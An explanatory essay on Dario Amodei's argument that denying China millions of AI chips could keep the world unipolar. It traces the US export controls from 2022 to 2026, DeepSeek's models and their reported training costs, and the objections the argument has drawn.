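# The unipolar versus bipolar world argument for denying China AI chips

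## DeepSeek, AI chips and the US export controls in January 2025

The unipolar versus bipolar world argument is a case for keeping advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, out of China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made it in his January 29, 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China got that many too, both countries would have such AI and the world would be bipolar. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and the world would be unipolar. Amodei preferred the unipolar world and thought only well-enforced US export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

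He was responding to the news that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released two strong and apparently very cheap models. Many people had concluded that the export controls no longer mattered.

### Chips, compute and training

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies and adds these numbers billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. An AI chip such as the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, does thousands at once and has very fast memory beside it to keep it supplied with numbers.

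Training sets a model's parameters. A computer gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours, a figure cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That would take one chip about 318 years but two thousand chips only about eight weeks, which is why companies train on thousands at once. The chips split the data and the model between them and have to keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between chips matters almost as much as the speed of the chips.

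Compute is the total amount of computing work that goes into a training run or that a set of chips can do. Training with more compute produces a better model, and researchers speak of scaling laws because performance improves smoothly and predictably as compute and data grow. Amodei uses hypothetical figures to show that each equal gain in ability requires ten times the spending. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

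Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, which Amodei calls compute multipliers. With a 2x multiplier, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally about 10x, and he guessed that together they were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. Epoch AI, a research institute whose estimate CSIS cites, put the gain from better algorithms and model designs at 3x a year.

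Amodei argues that companies buy more chips as training gets cheaper. He thinks a smarter model is worth so much to them that they put the whole saving into training a better one, and spend as much as before or more. Stock market investors disagreed in January 2025, expecting cheaper training to reduce chip purchases.

The DeepSeek story involves two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. Given "The capital of France is", for example, training adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" a more likely next word. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This second stage was new in early 2025, and companies were spending little on it. According to Amodei, raising spending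 from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, so for a short time any company with a good pretrained model could add reasoning skills cheaply.

### The controls from 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, issued the first broad restriction on AI chips for China in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted the equipment China would need to make its own advanced chips.

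The bureau justified the controls mainly on the grounds that the Chinese state might use the chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and watch its citizens. It treated AI as a means to those ends. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* includes an account with a different emphasis from Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*. He says the "real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, and that scaling laws were what worried the administration. If Miller is right, the officials who drafted the first rule already reasoned much as Amodei did, although they did not put it in terms of a unipolar world.

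The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied with the rule. Instead, Nvidia slowed the links on chips it already made. According to CSIS, it blew tiny electrical fuses on its A100 chip, which cut the link speed but not the processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. With minor re-engineering, it did much the same to the newer H100 and called that version the H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the reduced link speed as 400 gigabytes per second.

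According to CSIS, these chips were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. Former officials told CSIS that the administration had seen the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to October 31, 2023, though that total includes chips with little use in AI.

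The October 2023 revision, which the bureau announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped link speed as a test. A chip now needed a license if it exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on "performance density", which is processing power relative to the chip's area. The density limit was meant to prevent workarounds such as buying many small chips that each stay under the processing power limit. The revision also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which until then could try to buy the chips abroad. According to an official explanation in Export Compliance Daily, chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

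Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 that fell below the new limits. It has fewer processing cores but keeps fast memory, a combination that suits inference (the running of a finished model to produce answers) better than training. The three chips therefore had quite different legal histories:

| Chip | How it compares with the H100 | Legal to sell to China after October 2022? | Legal after the October 2023 rule took effect? |
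|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | The full version | No: above both limits | No |
| H800 | Similar processing power, slower links | Yes: link speed below the limit | No: link speed no longer counted |
| H20 | Much less processing power, fast memory | Not yet on the market | Yes: below the new limits |

The 2023 rule took effect in mid-November of that year. Chinese companies could keep using H800s that had reached China before then.

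In December 2024 the bureau turned to China's ability to make its own chips. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It also added 140 companies and other bodies to the list of those needing a license to buy controlled American goods. The bureau now said explicitly that one of its two objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI "that has the potential to change the future of warfare". It was still legal to sell China the H20, including the high-bandwidth memory in it.

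The last of the four rules, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out its main terms. The rule dealt mostly with third countries, since a Chinese company could use American chips through a data center outside China. The US and 18 close partners could buy freely. Most other countries got a national allocation of chips, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. An American company with blanket permission to build data centers abroad had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the US and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the close partners.

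Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, so most of the new system was not yet binding when Amodei's essay appeared. The second Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

### The op-ed with Pottinger

Amodei publicly supported tighter controls before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. On January 6, 2025, the Wall Street Journal ran an opinion piece by Amodei and Pottinger (2025), *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and now chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

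Amodei and Pottinger predicted that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. They thought that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI would compound. Their main worry about the existing rules was that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centers with American chips in third countries. They wanted such countries to get the chips only if their data centers met verifiable security standards and they promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and to keep the largest data centers in the US and its closest partners. The Diffusion Rule, issued a week later, did much of what they proposed.

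They addressed the objection that countries facing these conditions would simply buy Chinese chips. They replied that the best Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were substantially worse than Nvidia's, and that China seemed to be struggling to make enough of them even for itself. The op-ed didn't include the figure of millions of chips or the contrast between a unipolar and a bipolar world, both of which Amodei added three weeks later.

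### DeepSeek's models and the market

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm and had been acquiring AI chips for years. By mid-2022, High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, according to Financial Times reporting cited by CSIS. Only four other companies in China had as many. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and started with far more computing power than a typical new company.

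DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained model, in December 2024. Amodei regarded V3 as the real innovation because it came close to the best American models on some important tasks for much less money, though he thought Anthropic's own model remained much better at real-world coding. The public hardly noticed V3. On January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, which added the reinforcement learning stage to V3. Amodei found R1 much less interesting as engineering, since it essentially reproduced what the American company OpenAI had done months earlier with its o1 model. He suspected R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning as it worked, which o1 did not.

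By January 27 DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW reported as the biggest drop ever for a US company. Shares in other firms that depend on the same demand also fell. Fortune (2025) reported drops of over 19% for the chip designer Broadcom and over 15% for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips.

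Much of the public debate focused on the training cost implied by DeepSeek's paper on V3. It was just under $6 million, and commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. Many in both the US and China concluded that the export controls had failed, and that a country did not need huge numbers of the best chips to build first-rate AI. If that were true, Amodei's argument would fail, because denying China millions of chips would not stop it from building first-rate AI.

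CSIS saw some merit in the first conclusion and rejected the second. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule had allowed. Many of its engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow links, which lends this account some independent support. V3 is therefore decent evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but much weaker evidence about what a Chinese company could do without good American chips, because DeepSeek had thousands of them.

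### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his essay two days after the crash. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls even more important than they had been a week earlier. He reasoned that if each chip now yields more intelligence, a country gains more from each one it gets, so cheaper training is no reason to sell China more chips.

Amodei helped to establish the scaling laws on which much of this argument rests. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, noted in a blog post about the essay that Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-written the original scaling laws paper in 2020. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the controls. His company, Anthropic, sells access to its AI model, Claude, and competes with DeepSeek, so a policy that leaves Chinese developers short of chips is good for its business.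 Amodei wrote that the controls were not a way to avoid competition, and that American companies would still have to build better models. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his factual claims against people who do not share it, though it does not make his argument wrong.

He asked the government to ban the H20, the only one of the three chips that Nvidia could still sell to China, and to close other loopholes before Chinese companies could go from tens of thousands of chips to millions.

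## The argument premise by premise

The policy argument takes up only a few paragraphs of Amodei's essay, but it draws on his earlier account of how training costs fall. Laid out in order, it has seven premises:

1. When training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on smarter models. Spending on training therefore keeps rising until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things.
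2. Building such AI will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and it will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will "definitely" have that many chips.
4. China's own chips will not be able to compete with American ones "any time soon".
5. Well-enforced export controls are the "only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips.
6. If China gets them, both countries will have powerful AI. That world might not stay balanced. China could put more talent, money and focus into military uses, and with its large industrial base this could help it take a commanding lead.
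7. If China does not get them, only the US and its allies will have powerful AI, "at least temporarily". Because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, there is "at least the possibility" that they could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Amodei concluded that the controls are "the most important determinant" of whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar. He was much less sure what would follow from having the chips. He called it "unclear" whether a unipolar world would last, and wrote only that the US and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. In a footnote, he said he wanted to keep China from military dominance, not from the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

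### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion assumes that millions of chips are both necessary and sufficient for China to have powerful AI. Amodei thought they were necessary because of the scaling laws. They are sufficient only if China also has excellent engineers, and he took DeepSeek as proof that it does.

Every premise about chips then has to hold. If tens of thousands of chips were enough, China would already have them. If American companies also fell short of the threshold, nobody would have powerful AI, and the world would be neither unipolar nor bipolar. If Huawei could make millions of good chips, or smugglers could bring in millions whatever the US did, China would reach the threshold with or without controls. And if Chinese companies could not afford millions of chips, the controls would make no difference.

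Amodei also relied on two assumptions that he did not defend in the essay. One is that a Chinese company needs to own the chips, but it might rent them in a data center abroad. The other is that China can get the abilities of American models only if it has the chips to develop them independently, but a Chinese company might steal a model's parameters or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei took no position in January 2025 on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

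The premise about reinvested savings explains why the leading companies will keep buying more chips, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, is a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Suppose that reaching it takes two million chips in 2027. If the number needed falls fourfold each year, in line with his guess about costs, the same AI would take 500,000 chips in 2028, 125,000 in 2029 and about 31,000 in 2030. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips in early 2025. The decline would probably be slower for China, since some of the savings come from better chips that the controls would deny it. At the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI estimates for algorithms and model designs alone, the number would fall below 50,000 in 2031.

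On Amodei's own figures, denying China millions of chips would keep the world unipolar for a few years at most, unless the US used those years to pull further ahead. He seems to accept this. Soon after the essay appeared, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible" and that the US should aim for two. He expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He said Huawei would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, which he considered too late to matter.

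A weaker case for the controls does not need a threshold. More chips let a country train better models sooner and run more copies of them, so controls that cut China's supply delay its AI and reduce how much it can run. 404 Media, a technology news site that quoted the two-worlds passage at length, made the broader objection that an American and a Chinese AI dystopia "aren't really the only choices available to us". Even on Amodei's own terms, there is also a middle outcome, in which China gets powerful AI a year or two after the US and has fewer chips to run it on.

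This weaker case doesn't need several of the premises. It would still hold if powerful AI arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, as long as China still lacked good chips of its own. It would also hold if other measures, such as better security at AI companies, mattered as much as export controls. The US lead wouldn't have to last either, because Amodei sees another use for a temporary one. He told ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, either would risk falling behind by slowing down.

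The weaker case fails if chips matter little to the quality and quantity of AI, or if the controls do not reduce China's total supply of chips. The latter could happen if the controls pushed China into making far more chips than it otherwise would have. The weaker case also needs some version of the premises about power, since a lead that brought no safety or security would not justify the lost trade.

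### The charge of contradiction

The essay angered many people in Chinese AI. One commentator wrote in *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* that many practitioners had publicly said they no longer had basic respect for Amodei and Anthropic. The commentator called the essay self-contradictory because Amodei played down DeepSeek as a threat but then called for a unipolar world to stop China from matching the US, and because he relied on a report that DeepSeek had smuggled chips but then claimed that the export controls were working.

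The complaint that Amodei contradicts himself about the threat mostly fails, because his two assessments assume different resources. He thought DeepSeek posed a limited threat with about 50,000 chips, and worried that a Chinese company with millions would pose a grave one.

However, Amodei also thought that DeepSeek's releases had made the controls more important. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". If he had expected it, it should not have changed his view much. The best defense is that DeepSeek removed a doubt about whether Chinese engineers could make full use of the chips. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer, so he had less reason for that doubt than the public did.

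The commentator partly misread Amodei on smuggling. Amodei described the 50,000 chips as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, and did not say that all of them had been smuggled. Only the H100s would have had to be, and in the interview he put those at something like 10,000. He also took the $6 million figure for V3's training run at face value and distinguished it from the company's total spending. He did not use the chips to dispute it.

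He answered the apparent contradiction by arguing that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, so they could leak and still do what he wanted. DeepSeek's 50,000 chips would cost about $1 billion, and he thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. A million chips might also be physically hard to smuggle.

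That makes his position consistent, but it does not show that the controls had worked so far. His evidence was that without the controls, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. DeepSeek's mix of chips suggests that the controls affected which chips it bought, but he also wrote that the company was not "substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies", which implies that the controls had not yet held it back much. DeepSeek's stock of chips is little evidence for or against his forecast that the controls could stop millions of chips.

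The same commentator saw a hint of hypocrisy in the contrast with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an earlier essay in which Amodei described how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, raised the same tension with Amodei, who answered that American companies could let people in China pay to use their models for developing drugs or producing energy while blocking work on weapons. In the long run he wanted international rules that gave everyone access, and he hoped the US would negotiate them from a position of strength. The reply is coherent, but it would leave people in China dependent on American companies for the best AI until those rules existed.

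### The Davos remarks and the North Korea analogy

Amodei had wanted a ban on the H20, but by January 2026 President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an upgraded H100, in return for 25% of the revenue, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, Amodei called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted.

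He was answering the argument, as he understood it, that selling chips would "bind them into US supply chains", according to Analytics India Magazine. He thought this might make sense for telecoms equipment, but not for AI. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, completed the analogy by comparing the sales to handing over weapons "and then bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing". It hardly matters that your own companies supplied the parts if the product can defeat you. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized much of the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but agreed with this passage completely.

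The nuclear weapons analogy counters the supply-chain argument only for someone who already accepts that powerful AI is close and will be decisive in war. It is also a poor guide to how much harm a particular sale of chips would do. A finished nuclear weapon is dangerous as soon as it arrives, whereas a shipment of chips adds to a stock that China already has and can be used by hospitals as well as armies. Whether 50,000 more chips matter depends on how many China has and what it can do with them.

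*The Adolescence of Technology* also argued that a bipolar world would be dangerous even if China never pulled ahead. If neither power could overcome the other, Amodei wrote, each could still use AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow their government. But a temporary American lead would only postpone such repression in China, unless the US used the lead to change how China behaved.

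### From two worlds to two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 14, 2026) replaced the two worlds with two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, the US has tightened its controls, and well-funded enforcement makes it increasingly hard for Chinese companies to smuggle in American chips or use them abroad. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies have few customers beyond a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies and scientific talent, strengthens cyber defenses, and gives the US leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade.

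In the other scenario, the US has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster across its economy and military, which shifts the balance of power in its favor. Its hackers gain access to more infrastructure in the US and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centers around the world, especially in poorer countries. They can export older chips for these because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, help meet demand inside China.

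Anthropic introduced the paper with a warning about China "even overtaking America", but this does not happen in the detailed scenario. In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months ahead". The gap between models in the paper's bad scenario is therefore close to the gap that already existed. Most of the harm in that scenario comes from China using AI more widely while American policy stays lax.

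On July 27, 2026, Amodei restated his position in a statement that Anthropic published. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that by then Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone could download, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei wrote that China could not build more powerful models than the US without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. He also acknowledged that distillation lets China "partially evade chip bans" and come within a few months of the American frontier.

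| Version | What keeping chips from China would achieve | Ways around the controls | Importance of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Only the US and its allies have powerful AI, at least temporarily | Smuggling and chips that the rules still allow | "The most important determinant" |
| Davos, as reported by Bloomberg, January 2026 | China does not get help building AI with huge security implications | Sales that the US itself approves | Selling the chips is "crazy" |
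| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Autocracies reach powerful AI a few years later, which buys time for safety | Sales of chips, chipmaking tools and data centers | "Perhaps the most important single action we can take" |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | With action on distillation, a lead of 12 to 24 months | Smuggling, data centers abroad, distillation, gaps in the rules on chipmaking tools | Essential, alongside action on distillation and exports of American AI |
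| Anthropic, July 2026 | China cannot overtake the US | Smuggling, other workarounds and distillation | The "most efficient and direct way" to stop an authoritarian lead |

The change from a unipolar world to a 12 to 24 month lead is partly a change of wording, since Amodei had already told ChinaTalk that two years was the most the US could hope for. But it matters to the argument, because China has no powerful AI in a unipolar world, whereas a country 12 to 24 months behind gets it soon after the US. The value of the controls then depends on what the US can do in a year or two. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, but three years is longer than the lead that he and Anthropic think the controls can secure.

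At Davos, Amodei said the US was "many years ahead" of China in making chips. On the same day, Google DeepMind's chief executive said China's technology was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Both could be right, but if chips decide who has the best models, a lead of many years in chips should produce more than a few months' lead in AI. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close through talent, smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and it has recently put more emphasis on the last two.

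In early 2025 Amodei was less worried about rented chips. He told ChinaTalk that the US could cut off access to them instantly, though he wanted the practice stopped eventually. By May 2026 Anthropic listed foreign data centers among the main loopholes. Its explanation may be correct, but it makes the argument harder to test, because supporters can take a wide gap between American and Chinese models as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they leak. Testing the argument requires separate estimates of how much smuggling, rented chips and distillation each contribute to Chinese models' performance.

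Distillation also weakens the step from chips to powerful AI. If a company can copy much of a stronger model's ability with far less computing, a shortage of chips no longer keeps that ability out of China. The shortage may still keep China from getting ahead, which is all that Amodei claimed in July. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, had already used more careful wording than "the most important determinant", calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. His claim could hold even if talent or new ideas mattered more, as long as the US government cannot control them.

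The 2025 essay was mainly about who would have the most capable models. Anthropic now describes four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. It ranks capability first, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. Chip controls cannot make American companies or agencies adopt AI faster, but they could slow adoption in China, because running models for hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips.

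## What DeepSeek's models cost to train

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 cost about as much to train as anyone should have expected by the end of 2024. If ordinary progress explains the cost, V3 gives no reason to revise his estimate that powerful AI will take millions of chips. If V3 cost far less than ordinary progress can explain, the estimate may be much too high.

### The $5.6 million figure

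The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in which DeepSeek (2024) listed the chip-hours for each stage of training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

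DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its cluster of 2,048 H800 chips processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days, so pretraining took less than two months. The company also reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat work, which would have raised the cost.

The $2 rental price is an assumption, because DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, mostly run their own data centers. A rental price includes a share of what the chips cost to buy, but only for the hours used. Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in the cluster would cost about $41 million.

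DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and data collection. Even the tiny post-training cost depends on earlier spending, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an existing model from its R1 series. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher whom CSIS quotes with approval, called the final run's compute a "very unhelpful" guide to a project's actual cost, but a useful measure of how efficiently a company trains.

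Amodei noted that outsiders can check the size of the model, whose parameters are public, but not the number of tokens it was trained on. According to CSIS, researchers at US universities reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's papers. This is good evidence that the methods work, but it does not confirm the training cost.

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in Nature that the R1 stage cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek used 512 H800s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* reports that training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and 80 hours for R1 itself, and that preparing training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total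 is about 147,000 chip-hours, so DeepSeek seems to have assumed $2 per chip-hour again.

The Nature figure supports Amodei's guess that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had raised the suspicion that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its January paper because the number would show that it had more chips than its public story suggested. The Nature figure counts against this, since 512 chips did the work in under two weeks. But the figure again covers only the final runs, and The Decoder notes that DeepSeek also used A100s for preparatory work on a smaller model.

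### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. Amodei's $1 billion is a rough guess at the price of the 50,000 chips alone. CSIS, citing Patel's firm, breaks the total down into at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and adds 10,000 older A100s.

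These numbers are much less certain than the chip-hours in DeepSeek's paper. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and Amodei wrote that "we can't be certain" the report was true. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses them for trading. Patel and colleagues mention H20s still on order, so some may have arrived too late to be used for V3.

If the estimate is even roughly right, DeepSeek's 20,000 H100s and H800s could supply about 175 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's training used only 1.6% of that. The rest was available for experiments, running finished models and unpublished training runs. Patel and colleagues say one new technique, multi-head latent attention, took a team several months to develop. They also mention reports that the company, with about 150 employees, offered some candidates more than $1.3 million in pay.

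Amodei used the 50,000 chips to argue that DeepSeek's chip count was within a factor of two or three of the major American AI companies', and that its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. The chip comparison overstates DeepSeek's capacity to train models. In earlier interviews he had said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this in a footnote but added that the correction "doesn't change the situation much". But if 30,000 of the chips were H20s, which have much less processing power, DeepSeek's training capacity was well below that of a company with 50,000 H100s. The reports still contradict the idea that DeepSeek was a tiny company working with $6 million.

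The Decoder found that outside estimates of V3's full cost ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The range is wide partly because there is no single correct way to divide the cost of shared chips and research staff among models.

### How DeepSeek made its models cheaper

Amodei singled out two of DeepSeek's improvements. Its use of a design called mixture of experts makes training cheaper, and its handling of the key-value cache mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

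A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. A mixture of experts divides the feed-forward network into many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts, uses only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. V3 also has some shared experts that process every token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it needs far less computing than an ordinary model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token.

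Keeping all the experts busy is difficult. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold the other experts sit idle and those experts learn little. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the error that training reduces, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, the system lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The correction affects only which experts the model picks, not how much their outputs count, so it interferes less with learning than a penalty does.

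To produce each new token, attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in the conversation. The model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation the cache takes up a lot of space. With multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2 in May 2024, the model stores one much shorter list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. According to Patel and colleagues, this shrinks the cache by about 93.3% compared with standard attention, so each chip can serve more users at once. The technique helps explain the low price of using DeepSeek's models, but not much of the $5.6 million. It would have helped more with R1, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts at each problem.

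DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and are faster to process. It scheduled the work so that chips exchanged results while they were computing, instead of stopping to wait. This was especially useful on H800s because the links between them are slow.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this was new. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American companies had used 8-bit training for some time, but that DeepSeek had achieved some things those companies had not. CSIS similarly concluded that American firms had already discovered some of the techniques and kept them secret, but that other techniques were new.

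### Amodei's calculation

Amodei started from his guess that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model he used for comparison, 9 to 12 months before he wrote. Over that time, a fourfold annual fall makes a model of the same quality about 3 to 4 times cheaper. He then judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, which means that a model only as good as V3 would have needed half as much compute to begin with. In symbols, with costs falling by a factor *r* each year and *m* months between the models, the expected saving is

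2 × *r*^(*m*/12)

With *r* = 4 and *m* = 12, this gives 8. Amodei concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8 times less than Sonnet.

Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is slightly worse than the trend. If it cost $45 million, V3 was 8 times cheaper and on trend. Above $45 million, DeepSeek beat the trend even on Amodei's assumptions. He knew the true number and wrote that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", which suggests that Sonnet cost less than $45 million.

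He used a time gap that slightly favored his argument. He counted 9 to 12 months up to the date of his essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and the same essay says the American models were 7 to 10 months older than V3. Over that shorter gap, the expected cost reduction is only 4.5 to 6.3 times, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than a threshold of between $25 million and $35 million, depending on the exact gap. That range falls in the middle of what "a few $10M's" might mean, so outsiders can't tell whether V3 beat the trend.

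He also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later, did better on almost all tests, and cost customers about a tenth as much to use. That is a price drop of more than sixfold a year, faster than the trend he assumed. But prices depend on profit margins as well as costs, and these were prices for using the models, not for training them.

The answer also depends heavily on the annual rate. The table uses Amodei's 9 to 12 months and his factor of 2 for quality, and changes only the rate:

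| Annual fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Expected saving | Sonnet cost at which V3 is exactly on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | Paper by Amodei's team, 2020 | 3.0x to 3.4x | $16 million to $19 million |
| 3x | Epoch AI, 2024 | 4.6x to 6x | $25 million to $33 million |
| 4x | Amodei's guess, 2025 | 5.7x to 8x | $32 million to $45 million |
| 6x | Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, 2025 | 7.7x to 12x | $43 million to $67 million |
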